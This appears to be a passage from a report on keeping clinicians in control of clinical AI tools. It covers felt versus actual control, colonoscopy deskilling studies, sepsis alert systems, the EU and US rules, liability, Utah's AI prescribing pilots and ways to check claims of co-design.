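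A doctor who expects to take the blame whatever happens will score high on the responsibility items, even if she had no way of stopping the tool. Teams should report the three groups of items separately, because a higher total might only mean that staff feel more exposed to blame.

An invented pair of tools shows how far felt and actual control can diverge. Tool A opens each alert with the words "You decide", gives its reasons in plain language and has a large "Disagree" button. But the alert also goes straight to the intensive care team, which comes regardless, and the vendor sets the threshold. Tool B plays a loud tone and shows a bare number. One tap cancels the review, and a staff committee can change the threshold. After a month, the figures are:

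| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for feeling in control (1 to 4) | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Reviews staff tried to stop | 50 | 50 |
| Reviews they did stop | 3 | 48 |
| Typical time for an override to take effect | 40 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Staff requests to change the tool | 5 | 5 |
| Requests adopted | 0 | 3 |

Researchers who relied on the questionnaire would recommend Tool A, even though 47 of the 50 objections to its alerts changed nothing. Staff may not realise this, because they see a message thanking them for their feedback when they press the button, and they are often with another patient by the time the intensive care team arrives.

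Tool B's low rating still matters because clinicians who don't feel in control, especially junior ones, may stop using the control they have. Better explanations could help with that. For Tool A, better explanations would probably raise the rating further without stopping any reviews.

### What clinicians say about autonomy

Of the five studies in Van Dort and colleagues' review that touched on autonomy, only two looked at tools already in use. Dietitians using a malnutrition score wanted to apply their own judgment and override the score when it seemed wrong. Users of the sepsis alert worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when a clinician disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment.

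Staff in at least four of the five studies feared over-reliance or a loss of critical thinking. One predicted that many people "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do", and had seen it happen. Another worried about novices. Both were talking about other people, which suggests that asking clinicians about their own over-reliance would miss a lot of it. The same fears came up in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 health professionals tried AI summaries of synthetic data representing people at risk of heart disease.

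Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, interviewed seven medical-imaging experts about their clinical and research work. The experts' trust in AI depended more on "contestable experiences" with it, in which they could challenge what it produced, than on whether they accepted AI in general. In clinical work, they also needed to supervise the AI's outputs and processes personally.

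If that is right, a hospital might earn more trust by making a tool easier to challenge than by explaining it better. Seven interviews can only suggest this, but a hospital could test it by giving two similar wards the same explanations and letting clinicians on only one ward correct the tool's inputs and get replies to their objections.

### Designs that prompt deliberation

Most decision support gives one recommendation and a reason to accept it. Some researchers add "friction" to make clinicians stop and think. Fregosi and colleagues are working on a "Judicial" design that presents two competing diagnoses with a persuasive argument for each, and the clinician chooses between them like a judge. One version uses a single system to present both diagnoses, and the other uses two systems that generate opposing arguments.

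Data collection for their main study was still under way in 2025, and the paper reports no results. The participants are clinicians and medical students in Milan, at least 50 according to Fregosi. They work through ten written cases, the first five with an ordinary recommendation and the other five with the Judicial design, and fill in the agency scale after each set. Fregosi expects a stronger sense of agency with the Judicial design but more accurate diagnoses with the ordinary recommendation.

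Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain any difference, because everyone sees the ordinary cases first. The wording of the scale may also favour the Judicial design. Many items are about the system's advice or recommendations, and a clinician who has received none can hardly feel pushed into following them.

Fregosi reports a pilot in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays and recorded their own diagnoses. They then saw two heat maps, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture, and could change their diagnoses. Accuracy was no worse than without the heat maps, and it improved significantly among the more experienced clinicians. The pilot did not measure agency. Fregosi also doesn't mention a comparison group that took a second look without the heat maps, so the second look itself may have improved accuracy.

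The design makes the system less honest. Its arguments are meant to persuade and, according to Fregosi, are not necessarily factual, so they can't faithfully explain what a model computed. The design also hides which diagnosis the system rates as more likely, which withholds a lot of useful information if the system is right 80% of the time.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

A clinician who can no longer work without a tool is less able to reject its advice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

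*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days without AI in the three months after.

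| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means the doctors found adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 17. It remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

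The figures also show why a hospital needs to measure detection before introducing a tool. A hospital that compared only AI-on and AI-off days would report a gain in detection of about three points. Yet detection with the AI on was about three points lower than before the AI was introduced, though that difference was not significant.

A heavier workload is another possible explanation. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, which would also help explain the disappointing result with the AI on. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

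The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, about 0.06, did not change. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for a precise comparison.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that behaviour changed but call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably spots growths, doctors can spend more effort exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.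 They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems fair, and call for rigorous trials.

### Follow-up studies

The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

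| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with AI was significant. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The Norwegian result does not necessarily contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI has gone. Even if that is right, skills could still be weaker during an occasional outage at a hospital that normally uses AI, since its staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to polyps of that size.

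The Norwegian study cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not improved their results, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had about another year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

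A Japanese study followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations continued to improve at examinations without AI, while those with lower rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over three years is hard to separate from any effect of the AI.

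*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. But in a survey of American health workers cited by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Coding is very different from bedside medicine, but a hospital could run a similar test by giving half of its new doctors the ward tool during training and later testing everyone without it.

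### When less discretion helps patients

Patients may benefit when clinicians have less discretion, if the tool performs better than they do. In the earlier 200-case example, the tool alone got 168 cases right and clinicians with explanations got 170, so letting clinicians override the tool added only two correct cases.

Suppose a new version of the model makes half as many mistakes. If clinicians respond to good and bad advice as they did when shown explanations, they would get about 180 of 200 cases right, while the tool alone would get 184. Letting clinicians override the tool would then result in about four fewer correct assessments.

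This situation is likely to become more common. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests and managing cases. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable.

Old skills can also become unnecessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon Tanner quotes, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they don't need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. But the ward tool still misses some patients who deteriorate, so nurses have to be able to recognise them without an alert.

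Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection during colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points. As a rough estimate, if AI raised detection by 8.1 points whenever it was on and lowered it by 6.0 whenever it was off, patients overall would benefit as long as it was on for more than about 43% of examinations.

However, the gain from AI may be smaller than the trials suggest. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have performed worse than usual because they were also using AI with other patients. The same concern could apply to *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. A fairer comparison would include doctors who had never used AI.

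Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. It would therefore make sense to check which overrides were right, and what harm they prevented, before restricting all overrides.

Clinicians can give up discretion over individual patients and still control the tool. For example, a hospital could stop doctors from cancelling reviews on their own at night, but let a staff committee raise the threshold or switch the tool off. The night doctors' override rate would fall to zero, but the staff would have more say over the tool than the users of Tool A, with its large "Disagree" button.

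## Keeping clinicians in control after the tool is installed

Ten people tried the ward tool's prototypes, with a researcher in the room to answer questions. If the hospital installs the tool on eight wards, perhaps 400 people will use it, nearly all of them for the first time in the middle of a shift. Junior doctors rotate every few months, so within a year most of them may not know why the threshold is 0.30 or who chose it.

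The model also changes. Suppose the vendor refits it on newer records, and the same patients now get slightly higher risk estimates. The threshold is still 0.30, but the ward gets 28 alerts a day instead of 20. Staff voted for 0.30 because of the number of alerts it would produce, so the update has changed the alert load they voted for without anyone proposing a new threshold.

### Two sepsis systems in use

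Two American tools for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have unusually detailed published accounts. Both went live before 2019. Models have become much more capable since then, but the pressures on the people who answer alerts have probably changed less.

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) started in the emergency department of a 285-bed hospital in November 2017 and spread to all its inpatient units in March 2018. When an alert appears, a doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. The screen lists the measurements the model used, with stars beside the most important ones.

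For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS in their daily work. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked each value against a fixed limit, as the hospital's old alert had done. They did not think understanding its logic for a particular patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore the stars. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on many patients, because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they knew how the developers had validated it.

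Clinicians did influence when the alerts arrived. After hearing from them, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to confirm. This probably delayed some warnings. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 53% they did so within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

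Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital launched in its emergency department in November 2018, gives no reasons for its risk scores. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain that clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better performance, partly because sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the scores on a tablet, reads the records of high-risk patients and phones the emergency physician. A patient goes on the treatment list only after that physician has reviewed the case and agreed.

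In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses liked the system, but the physicians trusted it less. Physicians sometimes asked why a patient was high risk, and the nurses could not tell them. One nurse said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

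One physician had noticed that ordering a blood culture seemed to lead to a phone call an hour later. The model's inputs include actions doctors take when they suspect infection, so the nurse may sometimes have called only to tell physicians what they already suspected. An explanation that named the blood culture would have let the nurse see this before calling.

### What use depended on

Staff at both hospitals kept using a tool whose reasoning they did not understand. This does not prove that explanations were useless. Neither study compared the tool with and without them, and the experiments described earlier found that explanations can influence clinicians without their noticing.

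Training may account for some of the difference between Duke's nurses and physicians. The nurses practised in person on a test version with invented patients, and the project team later sent them figures on the programme's success. The physicians heard about the system in faculty meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had also helped to design it, compared with one of the seven physicians. Several physicians said that feedback on patients they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught would build their trust.

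Van Dort and colleagues found similar problems with other tools in use. One user of a deterioration score had received little training on it. A malnutrition score ran at set times of day, sometimes before key data had reached the record. A better explanation could reveal the missing data but would not make the score more accurate.

Results for patients also seem to depend on what staff do after an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) studied two emergency departments before and after they introduced a model. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse reported telling the doctor about the alert, which nurses did in about 55% of cases. Nurses may have been more likely to pass on the obvious cases, so telling the doctor may not have caused the whole difference.

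Clinicians will ignore a tool that is usually wrong. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The article considers co-design a major reason for TREWS's better record, but notes that the systems differ in other ways. One difference is accuracy. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites an independent test in which 12% of the Epic model's alerts were correct, while clinicians confirmed 38% of TREWS's alerts, although the two figures come from different kinds of check.

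The same review reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The comparison was not randomized, so other factors, such as short staffing, could have caused both slower responses and more deaths.

### Powers a hospital can give its clinicians

Duke's team based its alert threshold on nurses' workload, agreeing that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold before launch. Staff using the ward tool could also vote on a number of alerts per shift and have the vendor work out which threshold produces it, so that their decision still holds after the next update. However, a fixed number of alerts would mean more missed patients in a bad winter.

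A busy doctor will tolerate about one tap and an optional line of text to record the reason for an override. The pause option in TREWS is worth copying because doctors who aren't sure yet don't have to agree or disagree. Staff also need to know who will read their reasons. When Sepsis Watch started, some physicians worried that they could be sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. A hospital can promise in writing not to use override reasons for discipline, but it cannot promise that a court will never see them.

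**Getting an answer to feedback.** TREWS had a feedback button, and the Sepsis Watch tablet had a two-minute survey. Duke's team made several changes in response to staff. It had nurses phone the bedside nurse directly about unfinished treatment, and it lengthened the comment box from 80 to 200 characters. After the interviews, it stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This last change probably mattered most to physicians, who had complained that the calls disrupted their work. The hospital using the ward tool could name one person who must answer every comment within 14 days, including requests the hospital turns down, and record the answers in the decision log.

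**Pausing the tool.** The first version of Sepsis Watch let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours, which hid the patient from the screen. The second version removed this option so that every patient stayed visible. The ward tool could silence the alert but keep the patient on the list.

Staff also need a way to pause the whole tool. During Duke's six-month pilot, Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time, which implies about 29 hours of downtime, and its data once stopped updating. If the ward tool is using yesterday's lactate results, the senior nurse on duty should be able to turn off the alerts at once and tell the committee in the morning.

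**Sitting on the committee that approves updates.** Duke's governance committee approved every change to Sepsis Watch. Its members were nursing, physician and administrative leaders, though frontline nurses also reviewed the second version before it went live. The first of the committee's four goals was to promote use of the app, which could conflict with deciding whether to restrict it. Its weekly report covered patient numbers and the completion of treatment steps, but not how often physicians disagreed with an alert.

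The ward tool's committee should include nurses and doctors who work night shifts as voting members. Before each update, the vendor can run the old and new versions on last month's patients and list every patient who would gain or lose an alert. Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, suggests governing predictive tools through their thresholds, alert burden and drift (the gradual loss of fit as patients and care change), among other things. Sepsis Watch used about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting trainees, and a small hospital that buys its tool from a vendor may have almost no staff time to spare for this work.

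### A monthly monitoring sheet

The committee can follow most of this on one page. The figures below are invented and describe a ward where every accepted alert brings a visit from the intensive care team.

| Measure | How to count it | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Tool's log | 600 | 600 |
| Overrides | Alerts that staff dismissed | 180 (30%) | 60 (10%) |
| Overrides later proved right | A doctor reads the notes and judges that the patient needed no visit | 153 of 180 | 45 of 60 |
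| Unneeded visits | The same check on 100 accepted alerts picked at random | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Explanation views | Alerts on which someone opened the details page | 90 (15%) | 18 (3%) |
| Time per alert | Median time from opening the alert to deciding | 70 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Feedback answered | Comments that got a reply within 14 days | 18 of 20 | 2 of 9 |

The override rate could have fallen because the tool improved. To check, the committee can estimate how many alerts were unneeded in each month. In January, staff rightly overrode 153 unneeded alerts and accepted an estimated 84 more (20% of the 420 they accepted), for a total of 237. In April, they rightly overrode 45 and accepted about 194, for a total of 239.

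The tool is therefore no better than before, but staff have mostly stopped correcting it. They prevented 65% of the unneeded visits in January and only 19% in April, so the intensive care team made about 110 more wasted visits. But staff also wrongly overrode fewer alerts, 15 instead of 27, and a missed patient can matter more than several wasted visits. The committee should look at those cases before it tries to raise the override rate.

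The other rows give clues to the cause. Perhaps new junior doctors arrived in February and got an email instead of training, which would fit the 15-second decisions. Longer-serving staff may have stopped commenting because nobody replied. The fall in explanation views is harder to interpret, because people who know a tool well may also need its details page less. The committee could compare doctors who started before and after February, and ask a few from each group what they do when an alert arrives.

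If the model had improved, the number of unneeded alerts would have fallen too, say to 120, and fewer overrides would have been a good sign. A doctor has to read 280 sets of notes in January for this check, so a small hospital may have to sample the overrides as well.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them. Under Article 13, a provider must make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and arrangements for human oversight.

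Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably cover the ward tool, whereas the Act's standalone list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a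 grace period for systems already on the market, which generally have to comply only once their design changes significantly. A hospital that wants these protections sooner therefore has to write them into its contract.

The Act leaves many decisions to the hospital and the provider. Article 13 doesn't require SHAP or any other explanation of each prediction, and clear instructions might be enough to comply. Article 14 requires the ability to override an output, but it is unclear how this applies to Tool A from the previous section. A doctor can disregard its alert, but the intensive care team still comes because of how the hospital has arranged its response.

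These articles also do not give ward staff a vote on the threshold or on updates. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Informing people is the third rung from the bottom on Arnstein's eight-rung ladder of participation.

### The American rules

The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, is not binding. It exempts some decision support software from regulation as a device if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient.

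The FDA guidance, transcribed in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lets manufacturers put most of the recommended plain-language account in the labelling instead of on the screen, so a ward doctor might never see it. But the agency wants information about the individual patient, such as missing data, in the output itself. It also advises manufacturers to start with the information that matters most to the decision, and says some may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation.

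Urgency can change how the FDA treats otherwise identical software. In one pair of examples, the agency would not enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements, but it would enforce them if the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The National Law Review reports that the new guidance drops most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed a different condition. But the FDA now explicitly considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendation.

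The ward tool is probably a device whether or not it meets the condition about independent review, and the guidance does not cover the other requirements for devices. The condition therefore gives makers of less urgent software a reason to explain it, but not makers of urgent alerts. The guidance also applies to the software and not the hospital, so it does not require a hospital to let a doctor cancel a review, even if she has read the basis for the alert and found a mistake.

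### Who is liable

Negligence and product liability law mainly determine who pays when a doctor follows a wrong alert or overrides a correct one. These laws vary between countries and between American states, and neither the AI Act nor the FDA guidance settles the question.

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective tool may therefore be able to claim against its manufacturer. The directive does not cover negligence by the doctor, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

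An override log could help either side in court. A logged reason such as "Seizure 20 minutes before blood test" shows that the doctor considered the alert and had grounds to reject it, whereas dismissing it after two seconds without giving a reason may look careless. The physicians Henry and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. If the hospital expects its staff to take that responsibility, it should at least make sure they can stop any action the tool starts. It can also agree to cover the legal costs of anyone who overrides an alert in good faith.

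### Utah's prescribing pilot

Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed topical acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. Patients upload photographs and health information, and the system recommends a treatment. Physicians supervise the system less as the pilot progresses, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next several hundred, physicians review prescriptions only after the AI has issued them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians then check a weekly sample.

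Suppose the AI chooses an unsuitable treatment for one patient in 50. In the first stage, the physician can stop every bad prescription before a patient uses it. In the second, the physician can still find all the errors, but some patients will already have applied the cream. If the later sample covers one prescription in ten, the physician will see about a tenth of the errors, and patients will probably notice many of the others first.

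The AI could give the same excellent explanation for its prescriptions at every stage, but the physician would still lose first the power to stop them and then, in most cases, the chance to see them. Reviewing a sample of prescriptions can still reveal a rising error rate, and mild acne is a sensible place to try this approach because mistakes are usually minor. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

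The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), settles part of the liability question. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs, and patients who suffer physical harm largely keep their usual legal remedies. The company and two state bodies must sign any change to the safety protocol. The reviewing physicians are not parties to the agreement, so they can't tighten the protocol on their own.

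Doctors had objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *Fierce Healthcare's Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the pilot's second phase. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and argued that each renewal requires clinical judgment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). For the acne pilot, a state official told KSL that board members had helped develop the programme.

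### Patients who assess hospital AI at Stanford

Stanford Health Care has a panel of patients who help assess the ethics of proposed tools. Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Patient Partner Panel* describes ten patients who joined in autumn 2024, trained in the basics of AI and are paid for their time. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were new to the subject.

For each assessment, four of the patients get a plain-English account of what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what is known about its performance and how it might affect patients and staff. They discuss possible problems on a video call with a moderator. The ethics team then drafts a report, and the whole panel can suggest revisions before the report goes to the hospital's leaders.

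In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) conclude that patient involvement is feasible and valuable despite the technical complexity. Their article draws on the experience of both patient representatives and the researchers who run the programme. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that 14 patient representatives were recruited, and quotes Mello as saying that after a year the panel had given useful advice without delaying assessments. She adds that people with long experience of care at the hospital can point out problems in the workflows where it uses AI.

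This account is encouraging, but it comes from people involved in the panel, and nobody has compared the panel's assessments with ones made without patients. The panel only advises the leaders who make the decisions, so it has less power than a committee that can refuse an update. It also mainly considers tools the hospital is proposing to use. To find out whether the panel's concerns were justified, the hospital could bring each tool back to it after six months with the monitoring sheets and a list of patients' complaints.

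## Checking claims that co-design restored clinician control

Hospital staff choosing a tool will often read that clinicians co-designed it and that it keeps clinicians in control. They can judge how far the evidence supports such a claim with six checks, most of which require only the published paper.

1. Find the exact wording. "Preserves autonomy" may report a finding, state an aim, or just mean that the software has a reject button. It helps to note which part of the paper the sentence comes from, because a claim in the conclusion may have nothing behind it in the results.
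2. Ask what the researchers measured. Ratings of trust, clarity or helpfulness do not show whether decisions improved.
3. Ask what they compared the tool with. If the comparison is with no tool at all, the result combines the effects of the prediction, the explanation and the screen.
4. Check whether the testers were also the designers. People tend to like what they helped to make.
5. Check who paid and who stands to gain. A financial interest doesn't make a result false, but it is a reason to look for independent analysis and for raters who did not know which cases involved the tool.
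6. Place the evidence on a scale.

| Level | Typical evidence | What it can show about control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinion | Interviews and ratings | Whether clinicians feel in control |
| 2. Simulated decisions | Past cases, some with wrong advice | Whether they reject bad advice when no patient is waiting |
| 3. Decisions in care | Records of what clinicians did after real alerts | Whether they can act on a disagreement, and how well they judge |
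| 4. Outcomes in care | A randomised trial that follows patients | Whether patients do better, which may reveal nothing about control |

Most clinical AI has never been tested in a randomised trial. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) found only five randomised trials that met its criteria, which must have been narrow, since AI for colonoscopy alone has had at least 20. The pooled improvement was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out one trial.

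### AICare

AICare predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. It draws the risk as a curve over the patient's visits, lists the inputs that mattered most, and adds a summary written by a language model. The claim to check is "without compromising human agency", quoted earlier from *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*.

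Senior kidney specialists and obstetricians worked with the developers through an unusually long design process, with six years of building and piloting. In early interviews, clinicians rejected models that gave a single risk score because they wanted to see how the disease had progressed, so the developers chose a different type of model. This gave the clinicians more influence than most participatory projects allow. However, this is the developers' own account, and it does not record who made the final decision.

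Sixteen people took part in the main test: eleven physicians, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. In a quiet office, each assessed ten past patients, five with AICare and five with a static record that held the same data but no prediction.

| Measure | Static record | AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
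| Seconds per case (12 participants) | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy (8 participants) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The accuracy figures come from one hospital, where eight participants got 29 of 40 cases right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. So participants became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate. They might have had better grounds for their answers, or only found the screen reassuring.

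The researchers deliberately included some wrong predictions but report no separate results for them. The model was right about eight of the ten patients at that hospital, so the eight participants probably saw about eight wrong predictions in total while using AICare, too few to draw firm conclusions from even if the results had been reported separately.

The study did not measure participants' agency. It had no questionnaire about control, and participants did not record a judgment before seeing the prediction. Because the test took place in an office, it also could not show whether a hospital would let clinicians override the tool. The closest evidence is that some participants challenged the tool. One chief physician distrusted it because it gave weight to cystatin C, a blood marker, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. Another noticed that the language model had flagged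 a digestive disease when the patient's record had a zero for it.

Screen recordings also showed that nine senior clinicians hovered their cursors over the risk curve more than three times as often as three junior ones. The researchers call this "adversarial verification", though the senior clinicians may just have been reading the chart. The researchers also warn that junior clinicians could become passive supervisors who accept the curve without checking it, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion about agency.

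The team recruited participants through professional contacts at hospitals where some of its members work. It is unclear from the paper whether anyone who helped design AICare also tested it. Most of the funding came from public bodies in mainland China and Hong Kong. One researcher had a Baidu scholarship, and Apple supported the hardware. None of this looks alarming, and the team's six years of work on AICare are probably a stronger reason for it to hope for good results.

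AICare therefore has level 2 evidence on accuracy but, apart from the ambiguous cursor movements, only level 1 evidence on agency. The study supports the more modest claims that clinicians influenced the choice of model, that 16 people found the tool less taxing than a static record, and that some of them questioned its reasoning.

### A prototype for eye specialists

*From Insights to Interface* (Arun, Dahlem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps ophthalmologists read eye scans. In describing the software's architecture, the paper states that "Clinicians remain in control of the diagnostic process". Here, control means that a doctor can accept or reject each suggestion and that the system logs the choice.

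The team presents its method as co-design. It drew on expert interviews from an earlier study, then had five ophthalmologists at a German clinic each try a simple prototype for about 45 minutes. The prototype showed simulated outputs because it had no working model behind it. The ophthalmologists rated it 82.5 on average on the System Usability Scale, well above the usual 68, and chose between alternative versions of five screen elements.

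This is a sensible way to improve a screen, and it produced useful requests. For example, one participant wanted a line to explain why they disagreed with a suggestion. The researchers also conclude that features such as editable suggestions "enabled participants to retain oversight", but there was no AI for them to oversee. All five participants preferred suggestions worded as facts to ones worded as questions. Following this preference could even reduce doctors' control, because they might find a suggestion harder to challenge when it reads like a fact.

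The evidence is level 1. Like the "Disagree" button on the invented Tool A, a reject button shows little about control by itself.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The evidence is much stronger for AI Consult, the generative AI tool used by Kenyan clinicians who took part in the interviews described earlier. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic record. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, a language model checks the notes so far. The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell they may ignore, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing.

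Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, say the tool came from "iterative co-design with frontline clinicians" and preserves their autonomy. Alastair Denniston, a researcher on a later trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can enter real workflows "without undermining patient trust or clinician autonomy".

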